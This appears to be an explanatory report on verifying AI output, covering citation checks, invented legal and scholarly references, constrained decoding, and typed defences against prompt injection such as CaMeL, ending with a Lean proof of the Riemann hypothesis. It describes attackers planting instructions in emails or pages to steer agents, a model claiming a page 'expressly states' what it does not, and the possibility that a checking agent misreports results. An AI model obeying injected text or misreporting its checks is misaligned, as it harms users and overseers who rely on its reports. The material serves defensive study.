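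1. **Claim filter.** A language model picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim. There were 658.
2. **Coverage.** A program tests whether the claim has a citation. Each citation counts only for the nearest claim before it. This left 645 claims, or 98.0%.
3. **Verbatim check.** A program tests whether the quote occurs in the cited section. All 645 claims remained.
4. **Support.** A language model reads the question, the claim and its quotes, and decides how much of the claim the quotes support. It found full support for 244 claims, or 37.1% of the original 658. It found partial support for 399 and none for two.

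The table gives the same percentages for eight of the models. The last column also counts claims for which a new search of the same guideline sections found the missing evidence.

| Model | Claims with a citation | Claims with a real quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | After a fresh search for quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
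| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The small models at the bottom often failed the tests that ordinary code performs. gpt-4.1-mini tended to group its citations at the end of the answer. Its coverage would rise from 50% to 86% if each citation could count for up to five preceding claims. The verbatim check rejected 31% of the quotes from claude-haiku-4.5, and would have rejected more than half if it had required an exact match.

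The check ignored differences in letter case, spacing, dashes and the guidelines' own reference marks. It also accepted a quote with an ellipsis if the fragments appeared in their original order. But it skipped fragments shorter than ten characters, which left a loophole. If a guideline contained the sentence "Daily aspirin is usually recommended for these adults", the check would accept "Daily aspirin is … not … recommended for these adults", because it would skip the "not". Quotes that passed by this route made up 7% of one model's total and about 2% or less of every other model's, so the loophole can't have affected the results much.

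The larger models' quotes were real and relevant, but often left out part of the claim. In one answer, claude-opus-5 wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The quote is a recommendation for counselling about "low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin to reduce the risk of preeclampsia". It confirms the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. It also begins in mid-sentence, so a reader cannot tell which patients the recommendation covers. A verbatim check correctly accepts this quote, but a hurried reader who sees the dose confirmed may assume that the starting date is too.

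Such additions account for 87% of the claims that claude-opus-5 failed to support fully, but they were seldom invented. Zhang and colleagues had a language model search the guideline sections for a passage stating the missing part, then ran the verbatim check on any passage it found. The search found a passage for 316 of the 345 claude-opus-5 claims it covered, which raised the total to 85.1%. Without this search, a gate that passed only fully supported claims would therefore have discarded hundreds that the guidelines support.

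Some of the shortfall came from the prompt, which asked for a "SHORT" passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage supporting every point of the claim, the rate of full support rose to 54.0% for claude-opus-5 and 88.6% for gpt-5-mini. Longer claims are also harder to support, and about half of claude-opus-5's claims had 35 words or more. But even among claims of fewer than 25 words, its quotes fully supported only 59%, compared with 81% for gpt-5.4. Chance also played a small part, as two repeats of the original experiment put claude-opus-5 at about 43%.

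All these figures depend on the language model that judged support, deepseek-v4-flash. To test it, two of the researchers labelled 70 claims and their quotes without seeing its verdicts. One agreed with it in 91% of cases and the other in 89%, and they agreed with each other in 91%. Both accepted all 30 of the claims it had marked as fully supported, although a sample of 30 can't rule out an error rate of several per cent. Of the 30 it had marked as partly supported, one researcher thought four were fully supported and the other thought five were. If the judge was equally strict with claude-opus-5, that model's true score would be about 45% to 47%, still far behind the leading models. Of two other models tried as judges, one gave claude-opus-5 almost the same score as deepseek-v4-flash did, and the other gave it a lower one.

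The judge received the quotes without the surrounding text, so it could not have detected an exception in the next sentence, like the one for embassies in the Canadian statute. GopherCite's reward model had the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a guideline can fully support a claim but be out of date.

### Cited works that do not exist

A simpler check tests only whether the cited work exists. The need for it became widely known in 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material, typically fake citations. He does not try to cover every fake citation.

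Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. Lee (2026) maintains a separate British list, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, which includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

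Models that look up documents before answering still make these errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools built this way hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Checking whether a case exists is easy, because published cases have standard citations. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free service from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it cannot find. Users still have to compare the case names, since an invented case with a real volume and page number would match a different case. Hicks also warns that the service does not check whether a case supports the point it is cited for.

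Scholarly references are messier. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked thirteen language models for computer science references, and that the models invented between 14% and 95% of them, depending on the model. The team also used a program to check 2.2 million references in published papers by searching for each title in bibliographic databases and then on the web. The program flagged 2,530. Sixteen people spent about a month checking these by hand and found that 739 were invalid, so about seven in ten flags were false alarms.

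The program counted a title as found if it was more than 90% similar to a real one, which allows for typing errors and bad scans. This permits about seven changes in an 80-character title, so a title with "ineffective" in place of "effective", which takes two changes, would still count as found. Only 0.4% of the references in real papers scored 90% or lower, so the threshold itself causes few false alarms. Many of the false alarms probably occur because no database lists everything that people cite.

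Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided this problem when they audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They estimated how many references were invented without judging each one. Until late 2022, a stable share of references had failed to match because of formatting errors or missing database entries, and the researchers attributed the rise after that to language models. They estimated that papers in four large collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, extending the trend up to August through the rest of the year. In August, the invented share was 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law, and below 0.4% in the other three collections.

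Human review stopped few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of them got past the moderators of arXiv, a large server for papers not yet peer reviewed. They also traced papers from bioRxiv, a similar server for biology, to the versions journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

An auditor who calls a real reference fake accuses somebody unjustly, so false alarms matter a great deal in an audit. A gate on an AI system can be stricter because the generator can replace a rejected reference. It can reject any reference that it does not find in a chosen database, though this will exclude some real but obscure works. It should compare authors and dates as well as titles, because Zhao and colleagues' method, which compares only titles, would accept a real title with the wrong authors.

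### Whether the cited page supports the claim

A correct citation to a real case can still come with a false quote. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an example from Charlotin's database, in which a filing cites a real decision, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with the right volume and page. The words it quotes about lawyers' duty to supervise do not occur in the opinion. Looking up the citation would not reveal the error, but searching the opinion for the exact quote would. If the lawyer had paraphrased instead, somebody would have had to read the opinion to check the claim.

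Verma tested whether language models could do that reading. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Verma assumed the originals were correct and altered some of them, either by substituting a different case or by changing only the page number. Fourteen models and settings had to decide whether each citation supported the claim, given the passage and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page.

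They caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the substitute came from an unrelated document. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The true rates may be a little higher, because a changed page number can by chance point to a page that also supports the claim. Legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

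Models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4% of valid citations but caught just 37% of those that pointed to the wrong page. GPT-4o caught 61% and wrongly flagged 35%. GPT-5.4, when allowed to reason at length, did better than most, catching 60% of the errors and wrongly flagging 13% of valid citations. At those rates, if 10 of 100 citations pointed to the wrong page, GPT-5.4 would catch six and wrongly flag about 12 valid ones. About 82 citations would pass, four of them wrong, so the review would cut the error rate only from 10% to about 5%.

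The models often accepted a wrong page if it was on the right topic. In one example, a brief quoted a legal doctrine about reading statements in context, and the altered citation pointed to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified it with words that are not on the page. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, GPT-5 similarly claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that it does not.

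A string comparison could have prevented many of these mistakes. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a quote, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page. When Verma told the models to look for the quoted words and to judge the page itself rather than its topic, they caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions and 7 to 36 points more in briefs. But false alarms also rose, by 1 to 25 points. Ordinary code can search for quotes far more reliably. It would also raise some false alarms, such as when a quote runs on to the next page or a lawyer has changed a word in square brackets, but a person can easily resolve these.

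A checker that tests only the quotes it finds is easy to evade. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a Delaware lawyer dealt with fabricated quotes in a brief by removing the quotation marks but leaving the false statements of law. After that edit, a verbatim check would have had nothing to test. The coverage test in the clinical study prevents this evasion because it fails any claim without a quote.

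Requiring a quote for every claim also excludes some true claims. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which could only be supported by a list of every president's occupations. Another of their examples is a claim about how many Wikipedia articles on plants contain the word "foam", which somebody would have to count. Verma notes that legal arguments often draw an analogy with an earlier case, and the opinion in that case may contain no sentence that states the analogy.

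## Outputs restricted to a schema or type

Often an AI system's answer goes to another program, which needs it in a fixed form. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to turn doctors' notes into database records, and every record must have three fields:

- drug: some text
- amount: a number greater than zero
- unit: mg, mcg or mL

A *schema* describes the fields a record must have and the *type* of value each may hold. In JSON, a common text format for data, a valid record might be `{"drug": "amoxicillin", "amount": 500, "unit": "mg"}`. A checker would reject a record with no unit, or one that gave the amount as "half a tablet". But if a model takes the dose from a note that lists 500 mg and writes 5,000, the record passes. Checking against a maximum dose for each drug would catch that mistake, but not an amount of 250 written in place of 500.

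### Blocking tokens that break the schema

A program could check each finished record and ask for another whenever one fails. Constrained decoding, which GopherCite used to copy its quotes, avoids most of these retries. For the dose record, it works like this:

1. Before the model writes anything, a program compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states that each determine what may come next. After `"unit": "m`, the next character must be g, c or L, because the only units are mg, mcg and mL.
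2. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose it gives 0.5 to "g", 0.2 to "L", 0.1 to "c" and 0.2 to tokens that the schema forbids, such as "illigrams".
3. The program masks the forbidden tokens by setting their probabilities to zero. It then *renormalises* the rest, dividing them by their total of 0.8 so that they add up to 1 again. They become 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.
4. The program draws a token from these new probabilities, adds it to the record and moves to the next state. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the record is complete.

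A finite automaton can't keep track of brackets nested arbitrarily deep. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the company instead compiles schemas into context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves.

According to the same announcement, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow complicated schemas complied on 93% of the company's tests, and adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%. In ordinary use, the model could still refuse an unsafe request, or its answer could reach the length limit before it was complete. Software can detect both cases, but not a wrong value in a valid record, which OpenAI also listed as a limitation.

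### How much of a schema the software enforces

Compliance also depends on whether the software supports everything in the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collects 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tests six constrained decoding systems. The table shows the results for a group of large schemas with 100 to 500 fields each.

| System | Schemas accepted | Schemas with a valid output | Valid outputs among accepted schemas |
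|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's system rejected most of these schemas but complied with all those it accepted. The open-source systems accepted many more but then often failed, sometimes because they exceeded the test's time limit. The open-source systems all ran the same very small model, so the comparison with OpenAI is rough. Google's system, the sixth, supported fewer than 1% of the large schemas. On simple function-calling schemas, all six accepted at least 86% and complied with at least 93% of those.

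Geng and colleagues also ran an official test suite covering 45 categories of schema features. They call a system *over-constrained* if it blocks valid data (a failure of completeness) and *under-constrained* if it permits invalid data (a failure of soundness). XGrammar was under-constrained in 38 categories and Guidance in one, but Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. An ordinary validator can check the finished output and catch invalid data that an under-constrained system permits.

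Masking can even save time. Without constraints, the model in the speed tests took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token. Outlines raised this to between 30 and 47, but Guidance cut it to between 6 and 9 by filling in text the schema already determines, such as field names.

Large schemas were still a problem a year later. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from documents. Each service supported only part of the standard schema language, and none produced a valid record when given company filings and a 369-field schema.

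Even when every record is valid, many values can be wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, then compared each value in the answer with the correct one. GPT-5.4 complied with the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct and 46.9% of its records entirely correct. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text extracted from PDF pages and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

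The strict scoring marked "United States" wrong if the expected answer was "American", and marked correct items wrong if they were in the wrong order. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9%. Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning where they could, so these figures probably understate what the models can do. But small models also show a gap between form and content. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) finds that masking removes their malformed outputs but leaves errors of meaning.

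### When the schema leaves no room for doubt

Constrained decoding can turn an expression of doubt into a confident answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "I don't know", 0.3 to answer A and 0.1 to answer B. If a schema allows only A or B, renormalisation raises the probability of A to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and of B to 0.25. The output doesn't show that, without the schema, the model would have said "I don't know" 60% of the time.

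The problem is worse when the correct answer isn't on the list. Doctors prescribe insulin in "units", which the dose schema above leaves out. If a note says "10 units of insulin", the model still has to choose mg, mcg or mL. Standard insulin contains 100 units per millilitre, so a record of 10 mL would be a hundred times the intended dose, and the checker would accept it. BoundaryML's *Structured outputs create false confidence* gives a less dangerous example, in which a model must fill in a receipt's fields from a picture of an elephant.

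Adding "unknown" to the list of allowed values fixes this only if the model uses it. Masking works on tokens, not meaning, so if the model gives 0.6 to the words "I don't know" and almost nothing to "unknown", the result is still close to 0.75 and 0.25. The prompt therefore has to explain the new value so that the model assigns the 0.6 to it instead. OpenAI did something similar in an example that extracts tasks from meeting notes, where the due date can be empty and its description says that this is for tasks with no stated date.

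The checker cannot detect whether an "unknown" was justified. A model that wrote "unknown" in every field would pass, so someone should also measure how often the model writes "unknown" when the note contains the answer.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking never makes the correct answer less likely, provided the schema allows that answer and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. At each step, masking divides the correct token's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens. That total is at most 1, so the correct token's probability cannot fall. In the example above, if A is correct, its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.75.

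But the probability of the wrong answer, B, also rises, from 0.1 to 0.25. The theorem is about accuracy, which treats "I don't know" and a wrong answer as equal failures. In a hospital, a blank that sends a nurse back to the original note is much better than a wrong dose.

### Distorted probabilities

Renormalising one token at a time can also distort the relative probabilities of valid answers. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. If a model assigns equal probability to all 32 possible strings, then removing the invalid ones should leave each of the 17 valid strings with a probability of 1/17.

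Masking instead produces 00000 with probability 1/2, because the first digit is still 0 half the time and the grammar then allows only zeros. Each of the other 16 valid strings keeps its original probability of 1/32. No valid string becomes less likely, as the theorem requires, but 00000 receives all the probability of the invalid strings.

This happens because the program checks only that a valid ending exists, however low its probability under the model. In an example from *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), the only valid ending after a certain opening has a probability of 0.0001, yet the complete output appears half the time. In a hypothetical case from Geng and colleagues, a model is about to write 89,000, but the schema forbids the comma, and the model writes 890000 instead, which is ten times too large.

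*Grammar-aligned decoding* is meant to preserve the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs. One exact method is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs. On average, this takes 32/17, or about 1.9, attempts for the binary strings, but a million if only one output in a million is valid. Correcting the probabilities at each step would require computing the total probability of all valid endings, which *GrammarRL* (2026) notes is generally impractical, so researchers use approximations based on repeated sampling. *GrammarRL* instead trains the model with the mask on, rewarding it for good complete outputs.

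None of this restores the "I don't know" answer that the constraint excluded. If A and B are single tokens, exact grammar-aligned decoding also gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

### The dispute over reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) reported that models reason worse when they must answer in a format such as JSON. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75% in ordinary text and 49% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 89% both ways. On classification tasks, where the model only picks from a list, JSON often did as well as ordinary text or better.

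Some of the losses came from the order of the output fields. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to join the last letters of several words with OpenAI's JSON mode on, it always put its answer before its reasoning, so it had to answer before working anything out. A schema can prevent this by putting the reasoning field first.

Kurt responded in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software. Geng and colleagues report that Kurt blamed poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. They then ran three of the reasoning tasks on Llama 3.1 8B with Kurt's prompts. Constrained decoding did not lower scores, and the best system, Guidance, raised them by three to four percentage points on each task.

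The drop from 75% to 49% came from an instruction in the prompt, without any masking. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two effects in six open models. They asked for one of four formats in the prompt, then repeated the test with masking as well. Scores changed significantly for 39 combinations of model, task and format. The request alone caused a significant change in 36 of these, and the other three changed significantly only with masking. On average, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points and masking lowered them by 1.6. Grammar-aligned decoding can therefore recover only a small part of the loss. Letting the model answer in free text and convert the answer afterwards recovered most of it.

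Three newer commercial models scored almost as well when the prompt asked for a format as they did in free text. With masking, one of them, gpt-5.4-nano, scored two points higher on mathematics in JSON than in free text, but 59 points lower in XML, another data format. This doesn't contradict Nguyen and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the reasoning is fixed. In this test the model had to reason inside the format, so masking could change the reasoning too.

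Nguyen and colleagues ran their own experiments with matched prompts and found that constrained decoding consistently did as well as free generation or better. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from adding facts about the task to the schema. For example, if the question asks for the last letters of four names, the answer must have exactly four letters.

The format penalty can also affect stronger models. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, and argues that commercial models seem unaffected only because most tests are too easy for them. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found that constrained decoding helped weaker models produce correct records but lowered the accuracy of one large model, Hermes 4 405B, from 92.5% to 35.0%.

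Results from both sides support letting the model reason freely and applying the schema only to the final answer. *CRANE* (2025) adds room for reasoning to the grammar, and this improved accuracy by up to 10 points on symbolic reasoning problems. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model writes without constraints until it produces a token that switches the schema on.

### Types in program code

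A JSON schema can require a field to hold a number, but program code must also satisfy conditions that depend on earlier code. If a function needs text, the code must not pass it a variable that holds a number. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that such type errors made up 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code from the models they tested. The other 6% were syntax errors, which a grammar could have prevented.

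In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` needs text, but `num` holds a number. Without type constraints, CodeLlama 34B finished the call, and the program did not compile. A type-constrained decoder prevents this by checking whether the unfinished expression can still become text. It searches through the operations available on a number, then those available on their results, and finds that `.toString()` converts a number to text. It blocks continuations that can't lead to text, and under this constraint CodeLlama wrote `.toString()`.

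This search is too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary, so Mündler and colleagues check only the token the model chooses and try another if it fails. The smallest model's first choice was valid 99.4% of the time. Generation still took 39% longer on average on one set of short programming problems and 52% longer on another.

Compilation errors in newly written programs fell by an average of 75% on the first set and 52% on the second. Correctness improved much less. For Qwen2.5 32B, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on the first set and from 76.3% to 76.6% on the second. Most of its programs had already compiled without the constraints, and a program with correct types can still fail its tests. For Gemma 2 27B, 26 programs that had failed to compile did compile with type constraints, but nine of them still failed their tests.

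In another example, a function for finding the largest divisor of a number returned nothing for some inputs. The type constraint forced the model to add a final return value, which was 1. That was sensible, but 7 would also have satisfied the type.

Some compilation errors remained because the guarantee applies only if the model finishes the program. CodeLlama once tried to use a sorting operation that numbers don't have. The decoder blocked it, and the model wrote `.toString()` instead, then added one text operation after another and never finished the function.

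More expressive types can rule out more mistakes, and in Lean a type can even state a theorem.

### Types as a limit on influence

Types can also protect an AI agent, a model that takes actions such as sending email, from instructions in the text it reads. Anyone can put instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Simon Willison, a software developer, named this problem *prompt injection* in 2022. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. One reads untrusted text but can't take actions, and the other takes actions but never sees the text.

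The acting model still needs some information from the text, and a type can limit how much it receives. A choice among four values carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Even a malicious page that completely controls the reading model can only choose which of the four values the acting model receives, so it can't pass on an instruction of its own.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) applies this to an agent that sorts bug reports. A program sends each report to a fresh model, which has no access to the network or the project's files, to check whether the report describes a certain kind of fault. The program then converts the model's reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats anything else, including a failure or a timeout, as "unclear". Each report can therefore pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information to the agent, as long as the timing reveals nothing more.

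The checker doesn't test whether the reply is true, and a malicious report can still cause a misfiling. But the design is meant to limit what can reach the agent, and the program enforces exactly that limit, so there is almost no specification gap.

Types with more possible values let more information through. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) lets the reading model return a number or a date as well as a choice from a list. A 64-bit whole number can hold eight characters of plain text, and ten answers, each chosen from four values, can carry up to 20 bits in total. An acting model is much less likely to obey a number than a sentence, but a false number can do harm if it sets the amount of a payment, and so can a single false bit if it decides whether the payment goes ahead.

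### CaMeL

Some tasks need free text from an untrusted source, such as an address in an email. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), can use such text without showing it to the model that plans the actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after seeing "alarmingly little progress" on the problem. The design, which TechSpot describes in plain terms, has three parts:

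- A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. It never sees the contents of emails or documents.
- A *quarantined* model extracts values from untrusted text. It has no tools and no memory.
- An interpreter runs the plan and tracks where each value came from. If a sensitive action depends on untrusted data, the interpreter can block it or ask the user to confirm.

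Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in the latest email. The plan is to fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the report there. The email can't add a step, because the plan exists before the quarantined model reads it. The email could still supply an attacker's address, but the interpreter records that the address came from an email, so it can ask the user before sending the report.

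A small type can make some of these interruptions unnecessary. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also tracks where data came from, gives the example of an agent that replies to an email and tags the reply with a category a quarantined model extracted from that email. Sending the reply fails because the category is untrusted, but succeeds if the program first maps the category to one of a small, fixed set of tags and relabels it as trusted.

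*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that agents completed substantially fewer tasks with CaMeL's protection than without it, though the drop was smaller for the strongest models.

One reason, according to *Twin Agent* (2026), is that a plan written in advance can't account for what the agent discovers while working. If a user says "do what my manager asks in this email", the privileged model can't plan the work without access to the manager's request.

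The privileged model can prepare for more possibilities by adding branches, but the plan soon becomes very long. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Plans for these agents averaged 41 actions and 40 branches, compared with five actions and four branches for CaMeL's plans on a standard set of simpler tasks. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on a language model's answer. If each of these branches runs once and depends on a yes-or-no answer, someone who controls what is on the screen could have up to 24 bits of influence over the agent's path. They still couldn't add a step, but they could steer the agent among a great many combinations of steps already in the plan.

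When an agent asks the user to approve risky actions, the user has to stop and review each request. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested agents that, like CaMeL, track where their data came from and ask for approval only when an action breaks a policy. These agents needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals than a basic agent without tracking and completed as many tasks.

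## The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude over several months. It was about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, with no accompanying paper. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library certified that the proof was correct, without needing to understand the argument.

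### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a mathematical statement such as 2 + 2 = 4 is a type, and the values of that type, called *terms*, are its proofs. The kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs, computes the type of a proposed term and compares it with the theorem. A false statement is a type with no terms, so a sound kernel never accepts a proof of it.

Here is a small theorem, in which ∧ means "and":

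```
theorem flip_and (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
#print axioms flip_and
```

In the first line, P and Q can be any two statements, h is an assumed proof of P ∧ Q, and the theorem to prove is Q ∧ P. The second line is the proof. The kernel checks it from the inside out:

1. Since h proves P ∧ Q, `h.right` is a proof of Q and `h.left` is a proof of P.
2. `And.intro` combines two proofs into a proof of both statements, in the order given. The whole term therefore has the type Q ∧ P.
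3. This is the type in the first line, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

If `h.left` and `h.right` were swapped, the term would have type P ∧ Q, and the kernel would reject it. Long proofs work the same way, except that their terms also refer to theorems the kernel has already accepted.

People seldom write long terms by hand. They use *tactics*, commands that run a program to build part of the term. The kernel still checks the resulting term, so a tactic can be complicated and full of bugs, and so can an AI model that writes the Lean code.

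The third line of the example makes Lean list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the proof depends on. Here there are none. If the second line were just `sorry`, a placeholder for a proof to be written later, the file would still compile, with a warning. The placeholder works for any statement, including 2 = 3. The axiom list would then include `sorryAx`, even if the `sorry` were in an earlier theorem that the proof uses.

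An author can also declare new axioms. In *The Math Is Haunted*, Abramov (2025) declares as an axiom that 2 = 3, then proves that 2 + 2 = 6 by replacing each 2 with a 3. Lean raises no error, but the listing of axioms would include the false one.

Most mathematics in Lean depends on at most three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another provides an element of any nonempty collection. The third allows equivalent objects to count as equal, much as 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same number.

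### Whether the statement is right

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a procedure for judging AI-generated Lean code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he asks whether the Lean statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in the kernel. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, answered these questions in turn in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

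The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis in terms of counting primes. If each whole number x above 1 independently had a 1/ln(x) probability of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. According to the hypothesis, the error for primes up to n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 in this case.

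Mathlib uses an equivalent version about the zeta function. For large enough s, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. Mathlib's statement fits on one line of code. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are exceptions because the function is known to be zero there. The exclusion of 1 is a technicality. Mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it a value there.

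*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced this statement. The statement existed before the proof did, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it. People can write a formal statement without knowing how to prove it, so it can be used to check proofs of open problems, which have no answer key.

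Proofs of other famous problems would have been harder to judge. Buzzard notes that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. Someone would have to read that code before accepting a proof of the statement as a proof of the conjecture.

Alpöge's code proves five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and another is a generalised Riemann hypothesis, the analogous statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are a family of functions related to the zeta function. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to all five formal statements and explains why they express the two hypotheses.

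### Whether the code compiles

When Lean compiles a file, it runs the tactics and passes the resulting terms to the kernel. Compiling is routine for a small project but not for one with millions of lines. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the code compiled.

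Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the day of the announcement. He reported that all 175,187 modules (Lean's term for files) in Alpöge's code compiled without errors, and that the five theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, and found no differences, showing that the proof did not rely on an altered library.

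Michael Rubinstein repeated the compilation and the axiom listing at the University of Waterloo, with the same result. By the time of the joint statement on 21 November, dozens of people had compiled the code, and all of them got the same exported proof.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI from the family that helped find the proof also helped test it. The agent could have misreported a result, by mistake or by deception. But ordinary programs did the checking, and both men published what others need to repeat it. Sutherland's page includes the exported proof and its digital fingerprint, so anyone can confirm that they are checking the same file.

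### Whether it proves that statement

A Lean theorem named `TheRiemannHypothesis` may not state the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community warns in *Did you prove it?* that it is easy to write a complicated statement and give it that name. Lean also lets authors redefine familiar symbols. Suppose a library contained its own zeta function, equal to 1 everywhere. This function is never zero, so a "Riemann hypothesis" about it would have a very short proof. The final theorem could look exactly like the real one, and the axiom listing would show nothing unusual.

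Lean's reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking such proofs with a tool called comparator. The organisation that develops Lean originally built it for competitions in which language models write proofs. Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes how it works:

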